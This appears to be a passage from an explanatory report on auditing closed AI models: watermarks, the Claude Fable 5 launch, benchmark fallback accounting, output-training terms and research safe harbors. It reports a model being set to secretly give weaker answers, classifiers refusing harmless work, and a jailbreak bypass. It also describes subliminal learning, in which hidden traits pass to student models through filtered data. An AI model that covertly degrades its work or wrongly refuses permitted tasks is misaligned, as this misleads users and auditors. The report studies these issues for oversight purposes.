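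Such a method would still affect many audits. Software that counts refusals by searching for apologies would have counted the answer to the painter's problem as a refusal, even though the model went on to solve it. The risk is greater for an audit of honesty, because an auditor might take a strange or irrelevant step as evidence that the model was hiding its real reasons, even though the defense had inserted that step. Two research groups could send the same prompts from their own accounts and compare the answers, but they would learn little if the system had flagged both accounts.

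### What watermarks offer auditors

Watermarks can also help independent researchers. For example, a team studying political propaganda could use them to check whether a set of articles came from a particular chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues note that style-based detectors are more likely to wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as people writing in a second language, as AI-generated. A watermark detector checks for a pattern that only the marked system should produce, so a writer's style matters much less.

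An auditor could also use a watermark to show that her evidence is genuine. If a company suggested she had invented a damaging transcript, she could submit it to the company's own detector. The EU code requires that users be able to download a signed result that identifies the text and records the time of the test. A positive result would be good evidence that the words came from the company's system, although it wouldn't prove what prompt she had used. The test wouldn't work for a one-word answer or for text she had heavily edited.

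Watermarks might also help settle disputes about whether one model was distilled from another. Rewriting a model's reasoning traces can embed a mark that later shows up in a student model trained on them. If a developer gave a neutral tester the key, the tester could check whether a rival's model carried the mark. The result would be more convincing than an accusation based on the developer's private logs.

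### Can outsiders test the watermarks?

The EU code gives independent researchers free use of detectors, with no limit on the number of requests. Companies may restrict detectors for ordinary text to "verified expert" users because watermarks in such text are less reliable, but they must include independent researchers in that group. In practice, the company decides how to verify researchers. The code also encourages companies to use rate limits against attacks on their watermarks, and a large reliability test could look like an attack.

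A researcher can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing without having the key, by submitting text written before chatbots existed and counting the mistakes. To support a claim that the detector flags no more than 3 human texts in 100,000, she would need to test about 100,000 texts without a false alarm, so unlimited access is valuable. Such tests are worth doing because theoretical error rates can be misleading. In the experiments by Verma and colleagues, detectors wrongly flagged between 4 and 10 percent of unmarked texts.

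Testing how often a detector misses marked text is harder, because the researcher needs a large sample of the system's outputs. If the watermark appears only in a chat app, she may have to collect those outputs by hand, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict automated collection from their apps.

The code requires companies to ban users from deliberately removing marks in metadata, the information attached to a file, but makes an exception for security audits and research. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so the rule doesn't cover its watermarks, and a researcher who paraphrases an answer to see whether its watermark survives doesn't break the rule. But if she used thousands of answers to work out which words the watermark favors, a developer could argue that she was reverse engineering its system.

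Keeping the key secret makes the watermark harder to remove, and harder to forge to make harmful text appear to come from someone else's model. But without the key, an auditor can't calculate how the watermark shifts a particular answer or turn it off to compare the results. A developer could solve this by giving researchers a test version with a different key and an off switch. The code doesn't require that. It lets companies test their own watermarks, using internal benchmarks until recognized ones exist, and makes involving independent experts optional.

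## What happened when outsiders tried to test Claude Fable 5?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it disclosed that the model would give some users weaker answers without telling them. Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days. The model's other safeguards still made it hard to test, and on June 12 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw it for more than two weeks.

### The safeguards at launch

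Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to vetted partners, but Fable has extra classifiers. Anthropic explained at launch that one detects cybersecurity requests, because the model is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Another covers biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer sure this was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A third detects distillation. Anthropic tuned all three cautiously so it could release the model sooner, and said they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

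According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report, the apps and the API responded differently to a flag. The apps switched to Opus and told the user. The API returned a refusal with a category label, though developers could choose automatic fallback instead.

Anthropic treated requests about frontier AI development differently. These included building the systems that train large models and designing the chips they run on. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original version of the system card, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

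- Software could change the user's prompt before the model received it.
- A steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations, could push its behavior in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning could change the model's behavior by training a small number of weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. It said it worried about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own, perhaps without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies most willing to break the terms would ignore the ban.

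### The reversal

Researchers began objecting within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed the next day to make the safeguards visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. By June 11 Anthropic had revised the system card, and requests about frontier AI development now triggered the same kind of fallback as the others. Anthropic had documented the restriction in a passage that most customers would never read, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the company had never documented it.

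Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert wrote that Anthropic was within its rights to use the visible cybersecurity and biology filters, even if they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests openly, and Anthropic then did something close to that. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

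Others objected to the restriction itself, which Anthropic kept. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, said that concentrating these abilities in one place would slow scientific progress.

One reasonable argument for secrecy is that a rival who can see every flag can keep rewording a request until it gets through. A visible classifier therefore has to catch a wider range of requests, and it blocks more harmless work as a result. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and if the 0.03 percent estimate was right, most customers would never have encountered it.

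But customers could not check that estimate. Anyone who got a poor answer about training a model would have had to wonder whether Fable had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer, so many more people would have had doubts than would have received weakened answers.

### What secrecy does to an audit

Suppose an auditor gives Fable 200 AI research tasks to find out how much it could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Without safeguards, it would complete 60 percent of them. If a visible classifier blocks 80 tasks, she might see 72 successes among the other 120. She can report that Fable completes 60 percent of the tasks it attempts. For the full set, she can say only that the rate without safeguards is between 36 and 76 percent, a wide range that includes the true rate, because she doesn't know how the model would have done on the blocked tasks.

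Now suppose a hidden safeguard halves the success rate on those 80 tasks. She sees 96 successes out of 200 and reports 48 percent. She has no reason to give a range, because the model answered every task. Her audit underestimates a dangerous ability, and running more tasks of the same kind would make her more confident in the wrong figure. If Anthropic later narrowed the safeguard, the model would appear to have improved.

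She would also have to doubt results that the safeguard hadn't affected, since she couldn't tell which ones it had. The low overall rate wouldn't reassure her much, because the safeguard targets requests like hers.

### What the evaluators measured

The visible classifiers caused a different problem. Evaluators knew that Opus had answered some of their questions, but had to decide whether to count those answers.

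Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable before its release and counted how often Opus answered in its place. Opus answered about 8 percent of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable in first place. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, the combined score was 53 percent, with Opus answering 9 percent of the questions. Based on those two figures alone, Fable's score without classifiers could be anywhere from 44 to 62 percent. The low end assumes that Opus got all of its questions right and Fable would have got them all wrong, and the high end assumes the reverse. Both extremes are unlikely, so the true figure is probably much closer to 53.

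The choice mattered far more on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. Another testing company, Vals AI, used Opus as a fallback because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives a score of 93.18 percent with the fallback. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable scored only 55.56 percent when Vals counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th.

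The two scores differ only by the refused questions that Opus answered correctly, which must make up about 38 percent of the test, so Fable refused at least that share. Fable must also have answered at least 89 percent of the remaining questions correctly, so its low score reflects the classifiers and is a poor measure of its knowledge of science. The overall Vals Index barely fell, from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, and a reader who looked only at that average would have missed the problem.

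Agents' Last Exam tests long work tasks in 55 industries. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, co-leads it, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6 percent on those in which Opus took over, for a combined rate of 22.0 percent. The refusal figure doesn't quite match these pass rates. If Opus had taken over 35 percent of the tasks, the combined rate would be 21.0 percent, and a rate of 22.0 percent implies that Opus took over only about 15 percent. The refusal figure may come from a different count, so it is less reliable than the pass rates.

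The evaluators ran this test in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which sometimes switched from Fable to Opus in the middle of a task. It recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so someone who saved only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the article's chart shows fallback on every task, so a score reported there under Fable's name would be a score for Opus.

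An evaluator can treat flagged tasks in four ways, each of which answers a different question.

| Question | Treatment of flagged tasks | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What can the underlying model do? | Turn the classifiers off | Requires special access, such as access to Mythos 5 |
| How well does Fable do when it answers? | Leave them out | 22.8% on Agents' Last Exam |
| What does an API customer get without fallback? | Count them as failures | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
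| What does a customer get with fallback? | Count Opus's answers | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |

Auditors who study dangerous abilities need to test the underlying model, because a jailbreak might defeat the classifiers or a thief might steal the weights. Those studying harm to ordinary users need to examine the answers users receive, including the ones from Opus. Auditors can fairly leave out flagged tasks only if they compare Fable with other models on the same remaining tasks, since the flagged ones may be harder or easier than average.

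A combined score can also mislead a bias audit. Suppose the biology classifier flags more questions from women because those questions mention pregnancy or hormones. If Opus gives worse medical advice than Fable, women will get worse advice on average even if neither model is biased. The auditor could correctly report that the product treats women worse, but to find the cause, she would need to know which model wrote each answer.

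### Misuse or copying?

Most of the disruption came from safeguards against misuse. Vals AI mentioned biology and cybersecurity, Artificial Analysis mentioned science questions, and Agents' Last Exam received notices that cited "cybersecurity or biology". None of the three singled out the distillation classifier as a cause.

The distillation classifier could still interfere with audits. These evaluators ran standard benchmarks, which look much less like distillation than a large bias audit does. Anthropic also tightened its distillation defenses in October, after these tests.

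The safeguard on frontier AI development is harder to classify. Anthropic presented it as a safety measure, while Lambert thought it was more about protecting the company's competitive position. It could well do both. In its visible form, the safeguard didn't stop an outside test of the ability it was meant to restrict. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1, released in September, ranked first on a five-task benchmark of autonomous AI research, with a score of 35.03 percent. Under the original policy, Vals couldn't have known whether Anthropic had secretly lowered that score.

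### The 30-day retention rule

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning, initially refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Anthropic had introduced a rule to keep all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It promised not to train on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. It wanted the data so it could detect new jailbreaks, find attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives.

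ARC Prize requires every model provider to agree not to keep data from its tests. Its puzzles measure whether a model can solve something unfamiliar, so the scores lose their meaning if the puzzles end up in training data. ARC accepts some risk of a leak when it sends puzzles to a company's servers, and it releases a new version of the test about once a year. Storing the puzzles adds to that risk even if the company keeps its promise not to train on them, because an employee or intruder could copy them. Some other evaluators also withheld their private questions from Fable, according to the DeepLearning.AI article.

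Anthropic has a good reason to keep records, since a classifier that sees one request at a time can easily miss an attack split into many harmless-looking parts. But the rule most burdens evaluators who keep their test questions secret, and their results are also the hardest for a developer to game. Anthropic could also find a red-teamer's unpublished jailbreak in its records and block it before she publishes. That would protect users, but other researchers could no longer reproduce her result on the public model.

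### Withdrawal and return

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government cited national security but didn't give specific details of its concern.

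Anthropic defended the model's safeguards as much more effective than those of any earlier model. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, which would get the model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests. At launch, Anthropic had acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one.

Anthropic (2026) later described a more limited bypass that Amazon had reported. By Anthropic's account, the technique only got Fable to do routine defensive security work that the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Anthropic worked with the government on a fix and trained a new classifier to stop the technique. The government lifted the order on June 30, and the models returned the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. While the models were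 unavailable, outside researchers with ordinary accounts couldn't continue any tests of Fable.

Those who had already tested Fable 5 found that their results were out of date. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8 percent. Mercor, which runs the test, attributes this to the new classifier, which sent more harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. Opus alone scored 45.3 percent, about 20 points below Fable's score in June. If that gap also held on the rerouted tasks, Opus would have had to take over about half of the test to cause the drop. The share could have been smaller if switching models in the middle of a task lowered scores further. Scores on Mercor's tests of other professional work hardly changed.

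Anthropic can cause further changes like this without renaming the model. It describes an adjustable "safety margin" within which it blocks many harmless cybersecurity requests to be more certain of catching dangerous ones. For others to be able to interpret a score, an evaluator therefore has to record the test date and the number of fallbacks as well as the model's name.

### Testing Fable 5.1 and 5.2

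Vals AI did something close to this for Fable 5.1. It still met frequent refusals, and used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score was 85.02 percent with fallback and 79.03 percent when tasks that used fallback were counted as failures. Vals also reported that 23 of the 267 tasks used fallback. These figures imply that 16 of those 23 tasks succeeded, and that Fable completed 211 tasks without help.

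LatchBio, a biology software company, still found that Fable 5.1 refused harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. On several of LatchBio's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. Before a typical mid-analysis refusal, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. An evaluator who counts such a refusal as a simple failure loses the evidence of what the model could do up to that point.

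ARC resumed testing Anthropic's new models in July. Claude Opus 5 came without the retention requirement, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives verified scores from the day the model was released. In September, Anthropic introduced an alternative to the 30-day rule for business customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes this alternative can protect data as well as a zero-retention policy while still letting the company police misuse. Anthropic lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the models available to commercial customers under the alternative.

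ARC Prize's *Results* now lists all three, with scores of 89.2, 90.0 and 93.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, one of its puzzle sets. The entry for Fable 5 has the model's June release date, but ARC declined to test it then, so the score must come from a later test. ARC's policy still requires zero data retention, so it probably used Anthropic's new arrangement or negotiated its own.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still sends many cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, although users can apply for adjusted safeguards.

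## May an auditor train on outputs to expose or remove bias?

Auditors usually just count and compare a model's answers, but some studies also train a second model on them. This is technically distillation, even if the researchers don't intend to build a rival product. Anthropic and OpenAI generally let customers train narrow classifiers on outputs, but they forbid training most chatbots on outputs, even to remove bias. Their terms are unclear about simple models built to explain a closed model.

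### A student that people can read

Researchers used distillation for audits before chatbots became common. Courts, lenders and police forces use risk scores, and the companies that produce them often keep the formulas secret. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) audited four risk scores without querying the models, using records that listed facts about each person or loan, the score given, and what happened later.

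They trained two simple models on the same records. The "mimic" model learned to predict the score, and the "outcome" model learned to predict the real event, such as whether a borrower defaulted. Both models add up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$g(y)=c+\sum_{k} f_k(x_k)+\sum_{k<m} f_{km}(x_k,x_m)$$

*y* is the prediction, *g* puts it on a suitable scale, *c* is a constant, and each *x* is a feature such as age. Each *f* in the first sum is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the prediction, and the second sum covers pairs of features that affect the prediction in combination. Because the contributions add up, the researchers could subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other model's curve for the same feature. If the mimic model adds more risk for women than the outcome model does, the score rates women as riskier than the outcomes justify.

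The workings of the first two scores in the table were at least partly known, so they served as a check on the method.

| Score | What it predicts | What the mimic model showed |
|---|---|---|
| New York stop-and-frisk | Possession of a weapon | Recovered the exact formula, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 for the three features used and 0 for the rest |
| Chicago Police | Involvement in a shooting | Used the 8 features the police said they used and ignored 8 others, including race and sex |
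| COMPAS | Reoffending | Rated Black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than outcomes justified; overrated women's risk |
| Lending Club | Loan default | Reacted much less to the 2007–2008 housing crisis than actual defaults did |

The result for COMPAS is less certain than the table suggests. Even the best mimic model was typically off by about two points on a ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues also found that COMPAS scores tended to be harder to predict for people whose outcomes were also harder to predict. The correlation was only about 0.1, but it suggests that COMPAS used information missing from the records. That missing information could explain part of the racial difference. The outcomes may also reflect past discrimination against Black people.

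An auditor could apply the same method to a bank that uses a closed language model to rate loan applications from 1 to 10. She wouldn't have to decide in advance which groups to compare, because the student would show the effect of every feature she recorded. Even if the bank removes race from the applications, she could include it to see whether the ratings still track race through income or education. The method works less well when the model reads free text, because the student can show the effect of an applicant's tone only if the auditor has found a way to measure it.

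An auditor's legal position would depend on how she got the ratings. The news organization ProPublica got the COMPAS records through a public records request to a Florida county. An auditor who sends test applications through her own account has accepted the AI developer's terms, but one who gets ratings from a bank's records may not have.

### A classifier that measures bias

An auditor with 147,000 medical answers could ask doctors to label 3,000 of them as safe or unsafe advice, train a small classifier on most of those, and test it on the rest. If the classifier does well enough, it can label the other 144,000.

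The classifier's mistakes can shrink or widen the measured gap between groups. Suppose it catches 90 percent of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. If the true rates of unsafe advice are 10 percent for men and 11 percent for women, the measured rates will be 13.5 and 14.35 percent, which shrinks the gap from 1 point to 0.85. If it instead wrongly flags 6 percent of the safe answers given to women, and still 5 percent of those given to men, the gap grows to about 1.7 points. The auditor therefore needs enough doctor-labeled answers from each group to measure the error rates separately.

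She could save the doctors' time by having a hosted model label the 3,000 answers. But the classifier would then learn the hosted model's blind spots, which is a serious problem if she is auditing that model. The classifier would also be trained to predict the hosted model's outputs, which matters under Anthropic's rules.

### A corrected model

To remove a bias, researchers can collect a model's answers, discard or rewrite the biased ones, and train a model on what remains. Perplexity, an AI search company, took a similar approach in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, which avoided subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. This avoidance also affected practical questions. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of asking how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect Nvidia's share price.

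According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, experts listed about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to find prompts about them. Perplexity selected 40,000 prompts, produced a factual answer with reasoning for each, and fine-tuned R1 on the results. It released the new model's weights as R1 1776 under the MIT license, which permits commercial use.

| Test | Before (R1) | After (R1 1776) |
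|---|---|---|
| Censored answers to about 1,000 sensitive prompts | about 85% | 0% |
| AIME 2024, a high-school math competition | 80.96% | 79.8% |

Scores on three other public benchmarks changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The correction clearly worked on Perplexity's own test and did little harm to the model's other abilities. But the human and AI judges looked for evasion and censorship, so the 0 percent figure doesn't show that the new answers were accurate or balanced.

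The figures also depend heavily on the choice of prompts and the definition of censorship. In the same test, the judges found that DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73 percent of its answers. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3 on 10,030 prompts chosen because they tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 gave a stock pro-China answer to 12.9 percent of them and refused another 0.5 percent.

Because DeepSeek released R1's weights, Perplexity could modify the model, and anyone can download both versions and repeat the comparison. An API can hide what the model would have written. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit that sent 646 sensitive topics to R1 through DeepSeek's API. For some of them, the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

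Perplexity could not have done the same with a closed model through an ordinary API. It might have fine-tuned one of OpenAI's models inside OpenAI's service, but the resulting weights would have stayed on OpenAI's servers, where outsiders couldn't inspect them. Perplexity would have needed Anthropic's written permission to train a general chatbot on Claude's outputs.

A closed-model developer's terms can matter even when the model being trained is open. The model card for Perplexity's *R1 1776* doesn't identify who or what wrote the 40,000 corrected answers. Perplexity was free to modify R1, but if a closed model wrote those answers, its developer could object to their use in training.

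### What a student can inherit

A student model may pick up its teacher's bias even after researchers have removed every biased answer from the training data. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and asked the student about its favorite animal.

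In one test, the share of a student model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 percent before training to 50.4 percent afterwards, but only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With no system prompt, the rate after training was 12.9 percent. A researcher who tests a corrected model under the wrong conditions could therefore miss a remaining bias.

The result also depends on how the researchers train the student. LoRA, the light form of training they used, keeps the original weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a product of two thin matrices:

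$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* controls how complex the change can be, and α controls its size. The animal preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights. Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile side effect of LoRA, whereas *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) calls it a fundamental vulnerability of distillation. Even if Nief and colleagues are right, small research groups have reason to take subliminal learning seriously, because they are likely to use LoRA, which takes little compute.

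Subliminal learning happens mainly when the student and the teacher start from the same model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports no effect when they start from different ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites more recent work that found transfer between different models when the training prompts covered many subjects. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that traits can also pass through code and written reasoning. Retraining R1 on its own filtered answers is therefore riskier than training an unrelated open model on filtered answers from Claude, though the second isn't necessarily safe.

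This safety research can't be done without distillation, since every experiment trains a student on a teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which OpenAI's terms allow. Nief and colleagues studied open models because OpenAI's API doesn't give details of its fine-tuning procedure.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also presents a way to look for an inherited trait without knowing what it is. The researchers train several copies of one model on different datasets from the same teacher, then look for a small change in the weights that all the copies share. An outsider checking a closed model this way would need its starting weights, which the developer keeps private.

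### What "competing" means

Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives more detail than the company's contracts. It first bans using Claude to train any AI model without written permission, but then allows training on outputs for models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as those for sentiment analysis, content categorization and summarization. It prohibits using outputs to train general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text, and also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models".

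That last phrase is a problem for auditors. A mimic model is trained with the audited model's outputs as targets, and a classifier trained on Claude's labels also uses outputs as targets. But so does a summarization tool trained on Claude's summaries, which Anthropic appears to allow. Anthropic may mean only to prohibit training a rival to imitate Claude, but auditors can't be sure of that.

OpenAI's 2025 API contract bans using outputs to develop models that compete with its "products and services", without defining "compete". It makes an exception for models mainly intended to "categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer doesn't distribute or sell them to others. It also exempts fine-tuning inside OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Business terms* contain similar exceptions. Neither OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, nor the 2025 API contract makes a general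 exception for research.

| Model trained on outputs | Anthropic's help page | OpenAI's 2025 API contract |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mimic model | Probably doesn't compete, but outputs are its training targets | Probably doesn't compete, but OpenAI could call it "model extraction" |
| Classifier trained on human labels | Allowed if it doesn't compete | Allowed if kept private; if published, allowed only if it doesn't compete |
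| Classifier trained on the model's labels | Unclear, because outputs are its training targets | Same as above |
| Corrected general chatbot | Prohibited without written permission | Allowed inside OpenAI's fine-tuning service; elsewhere probably prohibited |

A classifier that detects bad medical advice for women doesn't compete with a chatbot in any ordinary sense, since it can't replace one. Whether it competes with the developer's products is less clear if the developer also sells a content filter that does a similar job. An auditor who relies on OpenAI's exception can avoid that question only by keeping the classifier private, which prevents other researchers from checking it.

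Neither company's wording includes a general exemption for free or academic models, and OpenAI's *Education terms* also ban using outputs to develop competing models. A university's corrected chatbot could therefore count as a competitor even if the university never earns anything from it. The lack of an exemption makes business sense, because a free chatbot can take customers from a paid one.

The meaning of "compete" may remain unsettled for a long time because the 2025 contract requires OpenAI and its API customers to take most disputes to private arbitration, although OpenAI can still ask a court to stop unauthorized use. The contract caps most damages at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An auditor who had spent $5,000 in that time would face a fairly small claim, unless OpenAI could show gross negligence or willful misconduct, which might include knowingly ignoring the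 ban.

### Publishing the outputs

Other researchers may want to train on an auditor's transcripts, for instance to build a better classifier. The auditor is still bound by the terms she accepted, and Anthropic considers it a violation to support someone else's attempt to train a competing model. She could reasonably argue that publishing evidence doesn't count as such support, but a rival could train a competing model on the same files.

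Someone who downloads the transcripts without ever accepting the developer's terms hasn't broken them. Even someone with an OpenAI account has a good argument that the 2025 contract's ban on developing competing models doesn't cover transcripts another researcher collected. The ban applies only to a customer's own "Output", which excludes responses generated for other users. OpenAI's newer rules could change that.

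Publishing transcripts can spread legal uncertainty even if it doesn't transfer liability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) advises people who train on generated data to check the generating model's license as carefully as they would check the license of human data. That can be difficult after several parties have redistributed a dataset. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes building a Tamil language model, reports that one dataset was labeled with a license permitting commercial use, although the license of its source data did not permit it.

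They also distinguish a dataset's license from the terms of the service that produced the text. To avoid trouble with service terms, they used closed models such as Claude and GPT to plan the work, write code and write the users' side of training conversations, and open-weight models to write the replies that the new model would learn from. When they found that someone had rewritten 37 lines, including some replies, in a session with Claude, they had to document the exception and kept the affected set out of the released model's data. Few auditors would want to track every line this way, but those who publish transcripts can at least record which model wrote each answer and under what terms.

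### Could a narrow exception work?

Developers can argue that an exception for research would protect copying. A company could call its project a bias study, train on the outputs, and use the result in a product. Anthropic says fraudulent accounts have already exploited its educational and security research programs. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) raises the further concern that a model that reproduces its training data can pass some of that expensive data to a model trained on its outputs.

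A project's purpose is also hard to tell from its methods. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe questions to train its own models to steer away from sensitive subjects. Perplexity wrote new answers about censored subjects so that R1 would discuss them. A developer who saw only the first few thousand requests might not be able to tell these opposite aims apart.

A narrow exception could allow a verified institution to train on up to 150,000 final answers a year for a stated study of bias or safety. The institution could publish classifiers and simple mimic models, but not a model that writes open-ended text. The exception would not cover reasoning traces, which Anthropic considers more valuable to distillers than final answers.

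**The size limit** would restrict the damage from a mistake, since 150,000 answers is about 1 percent of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February. But Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was also close to 150,000, so the limit wouldn't reliably separate research from copying. It would have to apply to each institution rather than each account, because 24,000 fake accounts could collect 3.6 billion answers at 150,000 each.

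Limiting the number of answers researchers can collect can also exclude harmless work. Nief and colleagues usually generated six sets of 10,000 number lists for each experiment, so a study of ten animals, with one experiment per animal, would need 600,000 lists. Those lists would be of little use for training a competitor. A better rule would let researchers ask for a higher limit when the outputs are short or have little commercial value.

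The limit on the purpose of training depends on the auditor's honesty. A developer could ask for a research plan and compare the auditor's requests with it, but the developer would then also see what the auditor was about to test.

**The release limit** addresses the main risk, but only if the developer can detect violations. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test for whether a published model was distilled from a particular teacher. The teacher's owner supplies questions, and a neutral tester compares the suspect model with the teacher's reasoning. The test works best when the owner can identify the original distillation requests, which would be easier if researchers had registered their projects. It can't detect distillation when a company keeps the student model private. It can also produce false positives. If a developer tested 1,000 unrelated models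 and accepted a 1 percent risk of error for each, it should expect to wrongly flag about ten.

An auditor would need suitable technical access as well as permission in a contract. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defense that makes answers less varied when many accounts ask equivalent questions, without changing the quality of the answers each account receives. It acknowledges that this could affect large academic evaluations and recommends that developers offer approved access without the defense.

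With those additions, the exception would work well for mimic models and classifiers, which need fairly few outputs and are poor substitutes for a chatbot. It would be less useful for a corrected chatbot. The researchers could train one, report how much the bias fell, and let reviewers test it, but they couldn't release it for others to use. They could give their corrected training data to the original developer, which would decide whether to fix its own model.

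## What safe harbors have been proposed and adopted?

Permission to train on outputs would lift only one of the restrictions on auditors. Safe harbors are broader promises not to punish good-faith research. A company can offer a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue researchers, or a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts or cut off their access. Many companies already promise not to sue people who look for security flaws, but AI developers have been slower to protect people who study how models behave.

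### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted both promises for companies to adopt. A company that made the legal promise wouldn't sue or threaten anyone who did good-faith research and followed its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, bring no DMCA claim for bypassing safeguards, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

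Under the technical promise, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize researchers' accounts, and it wouldn't restrict research because the results might hurt its interests. It would also review access applications promptly and independently, let researchers appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly penalized.

In return, researchers would accept conditions borrowed from computer security. They would test only the systems the company listed, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and stop if they came across private data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

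The proposal covers any behavior of an AI system, including behavior that the usage policy forbids people to elicit. An auditor could therefore report biased medical advice as a flaw even if it involved no security breach.

Protection would depend on what researchers did, which a reviewer or court could examine afterwards. Someone who generated phishing emails and then sent them would lose protection, so Longpre and colleagues argue that the safe harbor wouldn't help criminals. Their most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

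A company can't guarantee that researchers won't be prosecuted. Getting an image generator to produce certain material can be a crime even in a test, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbors. They acknowledge that they wrote the proposal for American law and that it needs to address counterarguments more fully.

The paper came with an open letter to AI companies, which had more than 350 signatories according to Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024). Their *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* makes the case for a safe harbor to the US government. They point out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

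### Who would approve researchers?

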